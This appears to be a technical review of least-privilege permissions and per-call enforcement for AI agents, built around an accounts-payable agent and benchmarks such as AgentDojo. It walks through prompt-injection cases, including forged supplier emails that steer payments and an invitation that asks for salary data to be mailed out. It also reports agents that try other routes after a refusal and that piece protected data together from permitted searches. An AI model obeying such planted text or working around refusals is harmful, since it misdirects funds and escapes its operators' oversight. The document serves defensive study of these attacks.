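Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which to apply least privilege. The rules in the table are examples for the accounts-payable agent.

| Level | Example of a rule | What the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the model can see | Mailbox, orders, suppliers and payments; no refunds | A refund in response to a forged email |
| When the agent may call a tool | Payments only after an invoice has matched an order | Payment of an invoice with no order |
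| Which arguments it may use | Only the account in the supplier database; at most £5,000 | Payment to an account named in an email |
| How much data returns to the model | The price and quantity on one order | A draft that reveals another supplier's prices |
| What it may delegate | One attachment, to read | A payment by a sub-agent |

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks, found that the frameworks limit which tools a model can call but by default do not check the arguments of those calls. Unless the developer or the payment server adds a check, an agent allowed to pay one supplier £50 can also pay a stranger £50,000.

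A permission can also remain a risk after the call that needed it has succeeded. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege throughout a permission's lifetime. If the agent gets write access to the supplier database at 9 a.m. to correct one address and keeps it until 6 p.m., an attacker who hijacks the agent at noon can use that access for six hours.

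For delegation, *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives an exact rule. A scope has four parts: permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D, and prohibited combinations of actions X. When two scopes meet in a delegation, the result is

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A sub-agent gets only the permissions that appear in both its own scope and its parent's, but it inherits every prohibition from either. If the parent may not combine reading bank details with sending messages, no sub-agent may do so either. The protection depends on how finely the company classifies actions. If "update supplier" covers changes to both addresses and bank accounts, a rule about that action can't allow one and forbid the other.

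### Where the policy comes from

An auditor can read handwritten policies, and a hostile email can't change them. They work well for permanent prohibitions but badly for individual tasks, because there are too many tasks to write a policy for each, and a single policy broad enough for all of them will also allow many attacks.

Companies can instead reuse the roles they already assign to staff. Roles are simple to administer but coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a "support assistant" role, whose permissions should vary with the customer and the state of the ticket. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, treats the role's permissions as the maximum, narrows them according to the task, and then prohibits certain combinations.

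Another common method is to study the agent's logs and remove the permissions it has not used. But a new agent has no logs, and a permission that an agent has used may still be unnecessary, since agents often explore and may use a powerful tool merely because it is available.

The fourth method is to have a language model write the policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an earlier system, Conseca, in which the model that writes the policy receives only trusted information and ordinary code enforces the policy. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. Its system, CapScope, sets a limit on authority for the whole task before any text from the code repository is available, and sub-agents can draw their authority only from within that limit.

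An attacker's text can't influence a policy that was complete before the text arrived, but the policy's author also can't use legitimate facts that arrive later. For example, the request "Process today's invoices" doesn't include suppliers or amounts, so a model writing a policy from it can allow payments in general but not the particular payments that are due. The agent has to get those details later, and it should take them from purchase orders and the supplier database where possible, because an outsider controls what an invoice says.

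Most organisations will need a mixture: permanent prohibitions written by hand, a ceiling for each role, and narrower permissions for each task.

### Rules on tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) expresses a policy as a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments. One rule might allow the payment tool if the amount is at most 5,000 and the account is on a given list. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

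A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The task in it is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model limits the posting rule to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

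The same instruction could also manipulate the model that proposes changes, so Progent passes each proposal to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy allows and A(P′) is the set that the new one allows. If so, the change adds no permission and takes effect immediately; otherwise it needs approval. For example, lowering a payment limit from £5,000 to £2,000 is automatic, but replacing one permitted supplier with another needs approval because the new policy allows a payment that the old one did not.

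Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, and compared the results with those of the same agent without a defence. AgentDojo simulates banking, chat, travel and office work, with hostile instructions planted in the data that agents read. ASB has ten scenarios with similar attacks.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | Attacks that succeeded with Progent |
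|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed its legitimate tasks about as well as before. The first policy, without any updates, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

To imitate a careless user, the researchers had the system approve every expansion of permissions, so the solver blocked none of them. The low attack rates therefore show that GPT-4o wrote good policies, and they are weak evidence for the solver itself. The formal guarantee is that permissions never grow without approval, and its value depends on who approves. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its constraints. The solver can flag such a change for a person to review but cannot determine whether it is legitimate. On AgentDojo,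 only 6% of updates needed approval, which is probably few enough for someone to read them properly.

Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that need no extra permission, such as a seller tricking an agent into preferring one valid product over another. The forged invoice with a real order number is another attack of this kind.

### Scopes and resources

Many online services already define permissions as OAuth scopes. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) builds on these scopes instead of requiring someone to write new rules. It sorts tool calls into a hierarchy of permission groups, based on which scopes contain others. It then uses an integer program, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices, to look for the least permission that covers a task.

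Suppose the accounts-payable agent has to read messages and save drafts. We give each scope an invented weight: 3 for "read mail", 2 for "save drafts", and 9 for "manage mailbox", which includes both and also allows deletion. The program selects the two narrow scopes because their total weight is 5, which is less than 9.

Sometimes there is no single smallest permission that is enough for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether the best solution is unique. An agent that needs a supplier's telephone number might find it in the supplier database or in old emails. Either scope is enough, and neither contains the other. The choice then depends on the weight given to each scope, so whoever sets the weights decides whether it is worse to expose every supplier's bank details or every message in the mailbox.

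AC4A attaches permissions to data instead of tools. Each application arranges its data as a tree. In a calendar, for example, years contain months and months contain days. A permission combines a branch of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. When the agent makes a call, the application determines which permissions the call needs. If the user hasn't granted all of them, AC4A blocks the call and shows what is missing. For example, an agent that may read June and asks for 1 June to 15 July still needs permission to read the first half of July. The same permissions apply when an agent uses a browser, where AC4A covers up the parts of a web page that the agent may not see or click.

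Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and on a flight booking that used a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. AC4A blocked the calls it should have blocked, and those calls succeeded once the user granted permission. The demonstrations included no attack benchmark, rival system or measure of task success, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often it would hinder an agent.

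AC4A's weakest part is the mapping between an application and its data tree, which someone has to write and maintain. Anything unmapped on a web page stays visible, so a redesign could expose data without warning. AC4A also cannot compare amounts. To allow purchases under $200, the application would have to define "checkout under $200" as a separate resource.

### Permission for one task only

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that even a well-chosen limit is too broad. If a company caps payments at $500 and a user asks the agent to pay $100, the cap still lets the agent pay $499. In their system, PAuth, the user's signed request is the permission, and each service independently determines which calls the request implies. An example of such a request is "If the balance on my Citi card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account."

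1. The agent's software sends the signed request to both banks.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the request into a short program. This model has no access to outside content, so an attacker can't plant instructions there.
3. Ordinary code extracts from the program the call that the bank should expect. Sharma and colleagues call this a slice. Chase's slice is a transfer to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four, on condition that the balance exceeds $1,000.
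4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that also records which call produced the figure.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, calculates 1,200 / 4 = 300, and makes the transfer.

If a hijacked agent asks for $301, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user before doing anything.

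The test set had 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, and 634 hostile calls that changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task did not need, or skipped a condition. Under ordinary OAuth permissions, every call that changed only the arguments went through. PAuth blocked all 634, but a call counted as blocked if the user had to decide on it, so a careless user could still approve it. With the original wording of the requests, 71 tasks ran without interrupting the user and 29 led to a question. All 100 ran without interruption once the researchers had added missing details to the vaguer requests. These figures do not measure how well an agent does the work.

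PAuth requires every protected service to run a language model, or a company to run a trusted intermediary on the service's behalf. Each service also receives the text of the request. The translation cost an average of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model.

Under PAuth, a clerk who asked an agent to "process today's invoices" would have to confirm each payment, because the amounts are in documents that a model has to interpret. A more exact request might avoid this, such as "pay the total on purchase order 5512 to the account in the supplier database if the warehouse has recorded the delivery." All the values would then come from the company's own systems, so a false bank account in the invoice would have no effect. The delivery condition would also stop the forged invoice for goods that never arrived. But someone has to think of that condition, and the company's systems have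 to supply signed data.

### Testing which tools a task needs

*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests which tools an agent needs by removing a tool in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and checking whether the agent can still complete its task. It defines a tool's necessity as the probability of success with the tool minus the probability without it.

In one case, an assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Its success rate fell from 93% to 5% without the tool for reading cloud files, and to 8% without the tool for creating bug reports. Removing the command line made no measurable difference, although the assistant had used it in 31% of its runs. Without it, the assistant read a copy of the logs in cloud storage instead. A policy based on past use would have kept the command line, which is far more dangerous than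 the tool for reading cloud files.

Nobody can test every combination of tools, since even 47 tools have 2⁴⁷ subsets. PRISM makes 512 sandbox runs for each benchmark and trains a model to predict the results for the other combinations. It then groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role a mask, a list that marks every tool as available or not. Masks don't cover the arguments passed to tools. PRISM assigns each new task a role from its description alone. If two roles seem about equally suitable, it grants only the tools available to both and asks the user about the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

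The tests covered 325 tasks and 160 tools from the AgentDojo, τ-bench and ToolEmu benchmarks. The results below are averages over four models from 2024. RoleMiner is an older method that derives roles from records of past use. For the three restricted systems, the number of tools is the average per role or, for Progent, per session.

| Method | Tasks completed | Tools available | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
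| Full access | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
| RoleMiner | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

Luo and colleagues define blast radius more narrowly than usual, as the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker can reach after gaining control through one permitted tool. High-risk tools are mainly those that change data, send it out or run code. To find which tools are within reach, they draw a graph with an arrow from one tool to another if the first tool's output can serve as the second's input, or if text such as a credential passed between them in earlier runs. They then follow the arrows to other permitted tools, from the starting point that is best for the attacker. The bug-report assistant had 21 high-risk tools, and after pruning an attacker could reach only the one for creating bug reports, so the blast radius was 1/21, or about 5%.

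The measure counts tools, so a tool that pays suppliers weighs the same as one that posts a chat message. A cut from 100% to 15.9% therefore does not mean that the possible damage falls by 84%. If the payment tool remains, the largest possible loss may not change.

A more direct test used 486 attacks from AgentDojo. The agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of them when it had full access, 20.5% with Progent and 6.1% with PRISM. Shi and colleagues, who designed Progent, reported a much lower rate of 1.0% in their own test. However, they had a model write a policy for each request, whereas Luo and colleagues wrote a policy template for each class of task. The tests also used different models and defined a successful attack differently.

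With the restrictions, the agents completed 78.2% of tasks, so they failed 218 in 1,000, compared with 206 with full access. The net difference of 12 is small enough to be chance (p = 0.21). If the British accounts-payable agent failed at these rates, about 87 of its 400 daily invoices would go to a clerk instead of 82. If each invoice takes the clerk ten minutes, the restrictions would add about 50 minutes of work a day to the almost 14 hours needed for the invoices that fail anyway.

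That estimate assumes failures are obvious. The benchmarks count all failures the same way, but an agent that stops and reports a missing tool delays the work by a few minutes, while one that stops partway through a payment may cause a duplicate payment. The extra failures may also be concentrated in one rare kind of task. If the sandbox tasks include no credit notes, PRISM may remove the only tool that can process them, and every credit note will then fail. Luo and colleagues caution that real systems return more varied data than their sandboxes do, so their results may be optimistic.

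### Permissions that combine across agents

Luo and colleagues tested agents working alone. Agents working together may be able to do something no one intended, even if each has narrow permissions.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent can write notes about deliveries but cannot approve payments above £5,000. A second agent reads the notes and approves those payments. If an attacker hijacks the accounts-payable agent and makes it write "delivery confirmed", the second agent releases £40,000. A reviewer who examines each agent separately would find nothing wrong with either.

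Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, calls it decision manipulation when the agent that benefits from an approval can influence the agent that gives it. The theory covers two other dangerous patterns. In the first, an agent that can approve another's access may also be able to steer how that agent uses it. In the second, a chain of influence may connect areas the company wants to keep apart, such as finance and production systems.

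To find these patterns, Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something that the second reads. If two agents can message each other, the arrow goes both ways. An agent's effective reach consists of its own permissions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. Only links that span enough of the organisation count. The distance between two different resources is

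d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth, in the organisation chart, of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. In Parisel's invented company, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, one level below the top. Two sensitive resources, one in each, are 1.75 × 2⁻³ ≈ 0.22 apart. Two within the same finance team, three levels down, are 1.75 × 2⁻⁷ ≈ 0.014 apart. The security team chooses the threshold, which in the example is the distance between Finance and Engineering.

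A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective reach exceeds a set budget, someone has authorised every arrow, and none of the three patterns occurs. In the example, one agent requests releases and another approves them. Both stay well within the budget, but together they violate least autonomy because the requesting agent writes the evidence that the approving agent reads.

Parisel's threshold can exclude links that the method is meant to find. If the accounts-payable agent and the approving agent had access only to finance resources, their link would fall below the threshold and be ignored. The distance also does not depend on the operation, so it is zero between reading a record and deleting it. Parisel has not tested the theory on a real organisation.

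A company with a few dozen agents can apply the main idea without the formula. For each agent that approves something, the company can check the register for other agents that can write to that agent's sources. In the delivery example, the remedy is to have the approving agent read the warehouse's own records, which the accounts-payable agent can't change.

### Limits on totals

Harmless permissions can also add up within one agent. An agent limited to $5,000 per payment can still spend $1,000,000 by making 200 payments of $5,000. A daily limit of $20,000 caps the day's loss at that amount, however many payments the agent makes.

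A daily payment limit needs a running total, which most of these policy systems lack. A Progent rule can cap one payment, but its conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call. A PRISM mask can only grant or withhold the payment tool. The payment system is usually the best place to keep the total, because it handles every payment.

The spending limit must apply to all copies of the agent combined. If 20 copies each had their own limit of $20,000, together they could spend $400,000. The system must also reserve the money before it pays. Suppose the agents have spent $15,000 and two copies each request $5,000 at the same moment. If the system checks both requests before it records either payment, it will approve both, and the total will reach $25,000.

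A limit that is too low blocks legitimate payments. If a company normally pays suppliers $60,000 a day and limits its agent to $20,000, clerks must handle the other $40,000. The company could instead set a higher overall limit and a much lower one for new suppliers or recently changed bank accounts, where fraud is more likely. A daily limit also resets each morning, so even at $20,000 a day, a fraud that goes unnoticed for five working days can cost $100,000.

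Surapani and colleagues name bounds on aggregation as one of two main unsolved problems in authorising agents. They focus mainly on information. An assistant that can read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer a relationship that does not appear in any one of them. Total spending is easier to limit, because payments have a common unit and can be added up.

### Surveys on excess permissions

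Widely quoted figures from the 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey suggest that excess permissions are common and dangerous. NHI Mgmt Group's *How should teams apply CIS controls to AI agents and MCP?* reports that 70% of organisations in the survey gave AI systems more access than they would give a person in the same job. Organisations with over-privileged AI systems had an incident rate of 76%, compared with 17% for those with least privilege.

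The ratio does not show that excess permissions caused the incidents. Organisations that restrict permissions carefully probably also test, patch and monitor more carefully. An incident may also make a company more likely to identify excess permissions, since companies often learn that an agent had too much access by investigating an incident.

The two groups' incident rates can differ widely even if permissions have no effect. Suppose incidents depend only on how many agents a company runs, and 80% of heavy users and 10% of light users have an incident. If 90% of the over-privileged group are heavy users, its incident rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%. If 10% of the least-privilege group are heavy users, its rate is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%. These rates, though based on invented figures, are close to the survey's.

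Experiments are better evidence of cause because researchers change the permissions while keeping the tasks and attacks the same. The fall from 58.2% to 6.1% in the PRISM test comes from such an experiment, though the work was simulated. Least privilege very likely reduces harm, but a company should not expect to cut its incidents by three quarters just by removing permissions.

### Signs of a bad policy

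Unused permissions are the easiest fault to find, because the company can compare an agent's policy with its logs. The comparison should cover a full business cycle, since a tool for year-end adjustments may go unused for eleven months. The company could grant such a tool only in the month when the agent needs it. An agent may also regularly use a permission it doesn't need, as the bug-report assistant did with its command line. It is worth testing whether an agent needs a powerful tool by removing the tool in a test environment and running some typical tasks.

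Repeated denials can mean that the policy is too tight or that someone is attacking the agent, so the team should sort them by task. If every invoice in euros leads to the same denial, the policy probably lacks a permission. If the denials begin after the agent reads a particular email, the team should examine that email. An absence of denials isn't necessarily a good sign. AC4A has a mode that its designers call "YOLO", in which a model automatically adds any missing permission until the call succeeds. Sharma and Grossman say that this mode offers no security beyond a log.

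Users who bypass the agent are harder to detect, because the agent's logs don't record work it never received. A clerk whose invoices keep getting stuck may pay them by hand, lend the agent a password, or set up an unregistered agent with fewer restrictions. The denials then stop, so the policy appears to have improved. The team can compare the agent's workload before and after each change to its permissions. If its share of invoices drops from 80% to 50% in a month, someone should ask the clerks what stopped working.

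## Checking each action before it runs

A policy takes effect only when some component checks an agent's action against it before the action runs. Access tokens enforce only part of a policy, because a token that lets the accounts-payable agent update supplier records doesn't limit which account number the agent may enter.

### Why the model's choice is not permission

The simplest control is to write the rules into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They gave agents tasks in mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work, first with minimal instructions and then with six explicit rules about handling data. With the rules, the share of trials in which the final answer contained an exact protected value fell from 27.5% to 3.7%.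 But protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, down from 55.1%, and forbidden changes to the systems fell only from 8.1% to 5.5%. The rules mainly affected what the agents reported after they had read the data or made the change.

Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should treat a model's tool call as a request that a separate component allows or refuses. They accept that training can reduce forbidden requests. However, a trained model follows rules only most of the time, nobody can verify its behaviour against every hostile input, and the model produces no record of a policy decision. Training also rewards a measurable target that only approximates what the designer wanted, so an agent may reach the target in a way the company would forbid.

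Approvals given only at start-up become outdated. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an organisation that adds a third-party scheduling component to a customer support agent and grants broad access when the system starts. After an attacker compromises the component, the saved approvals let them use account-management functions and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

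Even a ten-minute token can remain valid after its task ends if the clerk, J. Marsh, cancels the batch of invoices after two minutes. The agencies therefore recommend that a central component make a new policy decision for each request.

### What the enforcement point does

The enforcement point receives each proposed call before it runs, with the tool's name, the arguments, and the identities of the agent and the person it is working for. The platform has to supply these identities, because if the agent could state its own identity in the arguments, a hijacked agent could claim to be one with looser rules.

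The enforcement point then consults facts that the model can't change:

- the policy for this agent, person and task;
- the current state, such as whether the task is still active and how much the agents have paid today;
- the source of each sensitive argument, for example the clerk's request, the supplier database or an email from outside.

The component that checks each call can allow it, refuse it, narrow it (for example, by returning ten records instead of all of them), or hold it until a person decides. If the component can't load the policy or establish the agent's identity, it should refuse the call.

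The log entry should include the task, the people and agents in the chain, the arguments with secrets removed, the sources that influenced the call, the rule that applied and the result. The agent must not be able to edit the log. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, a refused agent receives only a generic failure message, without the policy name or reason. The clerk needs the full explanation because the refusal may be a mistake.

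Surapani and colleagues estimate that fully evaluating an action before it runs may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, whereas a firewall applies a fixed rule in microseconds. At 100 milliseconds per call, an invoice that needs 20 tool calls would take two seconds longer. The delay hardly matters in accounts payable, but it could matter in a service that has to answer customers immediately.

### Where to put the check

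| Placement | Information available there | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The task, the earlier steps and the text the model has read | Calls that go around it, such as those from a sub-agent with its own connection |
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | The arguments and token of every call that passes through | Calls sent by another route; usually the task and whether outside text prompted the call |
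| The receiving service | The record concerned, and every request to that service by any route | Usually the task, the person and the earlier steps |

Surapani and colleagues compare these placements using a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. A check in the agent's software can refuse to send the email because the task doesn't require sending anything and the instruction came from the invitation. A gateway in front of the email service receives a call with a valid token and an outside recipient. Unless the call also includes information about the task, the gateway must either block all email to outside addresses or let this message through. The email service itself can stop a call that bypassed the other checks, but it can often identify only whose credential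 the caller used.

The accounts-payable agent needs checks both close to the model, where more context is available, and close to the data, where checks are harder to bypass. Its own software can check the task and the source of each value, while the payment server independently enforces the £5,000 limit and rejects any account that isn't in the supplier database. A company that already runs an API gateway can use it to check tokens and arguments much as before, but must also send it the task for task-specific decisions. A tester can send a forbidden call directly to the payment server to see whether it goes through.

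### Prompt injection as a confused deputy

In Norm Hardy's 1988 case, a user supplied a file name and the compiler used its own authority to overwrite the file. In a prompt injection, an agent similarly uses its own authority to act on an attacker's text. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on what the agent can do when it reads the text, not on how sophisticated the text is.

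One reason to check actions rather than rely on filters for hostile text is that an attacker can keep trying until something gets past a filter. If a filter misses 2% of hostile emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 of them has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through.

The change of bank details shows how a check on actions works. Suppose the supplier server offers a single operation for updating addresses and bank accounts, so the agent's tool can change both.

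1. Marsh asks the agent to process the invoices of 4 December. The policy for this task covers reading invoices, correcting suppliers' addresses and scheduling payments that match an order. It doesn't cover changes to bank accounts.
2. The agent opens an email that seems to come from a paper supplier. It contains an invoice and a request to update the supplier's bank details before paying. The agent's software labels all of this text as coming from outside.
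3. The model treats the request as an instruction and proposes a call that would replace the account number.
4. The enforcement point finds that the token is valid and the tool is allowed. But the bank account field is outside the task, and the new number came from an email that anyone could have sent. Either fact is a sufficient reason to refuse.
5. The agent receives a refusal, the log records the call and its source, and a clerk gets a notice. If the invoice matches an order, the payment goes to the account already on file.

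Neither reason for the refusal requires anyone to recognise the email as an attack.

After a refusal, the agent may try another way to do the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to do this. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the intended limit. The accounts-payable agent, for example, is allowed to save drafts, so it might save one that asks a clerk to change the bank details. The draft should therefore show that the account number came from an outside email.

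### When the change is part of the task

Suppose Marsh instead asks the agent to update the bank details of any supplier that has reported a change, and then process the invoices. The bank account field is now part of the task, so the first reason for refusing no longer applies. The second reason doesn't help either, because genuine notices also arrive by email. A rule that rejects account numbers from emails would block the forged change, but also every real one.

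The company could accept notices only from the email address on file. This would stop most strangers, but not a thief who has broken into the supplier's mailbox. Because the email can't prove that the supplier has a new account, someone has to confirm it another way, for example by calling the phone number that was on file before the email arrived. The enforcement point can hold the change until a clerk records that call.

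### How ToolFence checks arguments

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that checks both the tool an agent uses and the values, or arguments, it enters. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. This model receives only the request and reviewed descriptions of the tools. Each permission specifies a tool, how many times the agent may use it, the stage of the task, and the source of every sensitive argument. The source can be the user's request or a particular field in a specific tool's output.

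Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay. The permission covers one $100 payment to BillPay. If a hostile message leads the agent to propose paying $100 to Mallory instead, ordinary code compares the recipients and refuses the call. The code also reserves the permitted use before it sends the payment. If the connection then fails and nobody knows whether the payment went through, the reservation remains, so the agent can't pay twice.

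Li and colleagues represent these rules as a Petri net, a type of diagram in which an action can happen only when the required tokens are in place. Text from a tool can supply a value for a call but can't create a permission token. If the agent needs a step that isn't on the original list, a second isolated model decides whether to add a permission, and the ordinary code then checks the call against it.

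The table gives the results for agents running on the model Qwen3-max. Each cell shows the figure without a defence and then with ToolFence.

| Benchmark and type of attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: instructions in data | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 55.2% → 62.1% |
| ASB: instructions in data and in the agent's memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% |
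| MCPTox: instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% | 43.4% → 56.2% |
| AgentLAB: long attacks spread over several records | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% | 35.1% → 50.3% |

On 200 AgentDojo cases, the average time per case rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks where every value came from, took 81.7 seconds.

To measure false refusals, Li and colleagues tested ToolFence's rules for added permissions on a separate set of proposed calls. The rules allowed all 227 legitimate calls and 5 of the 285 unauthorised ones. The researchers excluded another 39 calls, which they classed as model errors. With no wrong refusals in 227 legitimate calls, the actual rate could still be about 1.3%. At that rate, if each of the 400 daily invoices needed one such call, the rules would wrongly refuse about five a day.

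Removing parts of the system shows what each contributes. On ASB with a different model, Llama 3.3, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against the full system and 24.0% succeeded without the checks on arguments. When the system could not add permissions during a task, few attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% for the full system and 40.1% with no defence. A permission list fixed in advance evidently blocks a good deal of legitimate work.

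All five unauthorised calls that got through came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". The account number matched the request, so it passed the source check. Li and colleagues call this an intrinsic limit of checking where values come from. The same limit applies to the changed version of the invoice case, because the task itself directs the agent to the source that the attacker controls.

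The long attacks succeed for a related reason. The attacker spreads instructions over several records until the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model may then permit it. ToolFence's low figures on the other benchmarks come from existing collections of attacks, so an attacker who had studied ToolFence might do better.

### Out-of-band enforcement

Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda put the check in a proxy between the agent and the systems it uses. They call this out-of-band enforcement because the agent can't read or change the policy. The data's owner sets the maximum access, and whoever builds an agent can only narrow it.

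The proxy checks the response as well as the request. It can restrict a query before sending it, then remove records, fields or pieces of text from the result before the model receives them. An agent that needs a supplier's telephone number could get the supplier's record without the bank account details. A hijacked agent therefore has fewer secrets to leak.

The test compared agents that had only the six written rules with agents that also had the proxy. It used 71 tasks and four models. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or the agent completed a forbidden change.

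| Outcome | Written rules only | Written rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Tasks fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Tasks fulfilled safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The groups of similar tasks varied in size. When every group counts equally, the proxy reduces failures by 41.2 percentage points, which is less than the table suggests but still large.

The fall in fulfilled tasks is partly intended. Twelve of the 71 tasks required something that the policy refused or held for approval, and the agents fulfilled none of these with the proxy in place. They fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks where the proxy narrowed the request or the data. Only five tasks were meant to pass through unchanged, too few to establish how often the proxy would wrongly block ordinary work. Millstone and colleagues also didn't measure how much delay the proxy adds, although it makes no extra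 model calls.

The paper also tested a second model as a reviewer, which read the agent's messages after the tools had run and could replace unsafe ones. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, no trials with the proxy had a failure, but 58.6% of trials with the reviewer did, because the data had already reached the model and the changes had already been made.

The proxy did not stop every leak. Four final answers contained a protected email address that the agent had worked out from a visible name and the company's usual address format. Another agent searched a hidden email field and reported two matches for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". Each search was permitted, but together the counts revealed much of the address. The proxy could hide the counts or limit the number of searches, but Millstone and colleagues tested neither.

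### What the review of 89 sources found

Surapani and colleagues compared ten kinds of mechanism, such as workload identity and sandboxing, against seven requirements for authorising agents. The table groups their findings by the question a company would ask.

| Question | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who is acting, and for how long? | Workload identity and short-lived tokens, which work well within one organisation | Tracing and revocation across organisations; permissions that end with the task |
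| What did the person delegate? | Formats for detailed and progressively narrower permissions | A shared vocabulary, so that the receiving service can verify them |
| Does an independent check cover every call? | Several working designs | A standard that ensures it in every framework |
| Can someone reconstruct the action later? | Tamper-resistant logs within one organisation | A way to join the logs of several organisations |
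| What do permitted actions add up to? | Partial methods at best | A way to limit the combined use of information to what the task needs |

Only two of the review's 70 ratings, one for each pair of mechanism and requirement, were "complete", and both apply to a narrow problem. For example, a sandbox can fully control which files a program touches, but it can't determine whether a payment is correct.

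Surapani and colleagues then applied the requirements to three possible deployments: an MCP server with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and a workflow across two companies. None narrowed permissions from one agent to the next or limited the combined effect of permitted actions. The review attributes most of these gaps to components passing along a credential but no description of the task. ToolFence, which appeared after the review, ties permissions to a task, but a service at another company would have no standard way to read them.

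The ratings are informed judgments by two of the review's four authors, and many of the 89 sources are preprints. The review also criticises studies for almost always omitting the rate at which a defence refuses legitimate work. A defence that refuses everything would stop every attack, so a company should ask for this figure before buying a defence.

### What human approval adds

A person can check things that the enforcement point can't, such as whether the paper supplier has a new bank account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse. They add that the system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision could skip the approval.

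NIST warns that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them, so their approval no longer shows that they considered the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and does not necessarily mean that the user trusts the agent more.

The best figures on human approval come from coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission requests. The high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably for safe commands. Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous ones. The website Hyrax reports that testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands (143 of 1,053), while an automated classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after more than 50 requests. Anthropic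 used the comparison to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result.

Fatigue explains only part of this poor performance, because the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even at the start. The requests may also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave too little information. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

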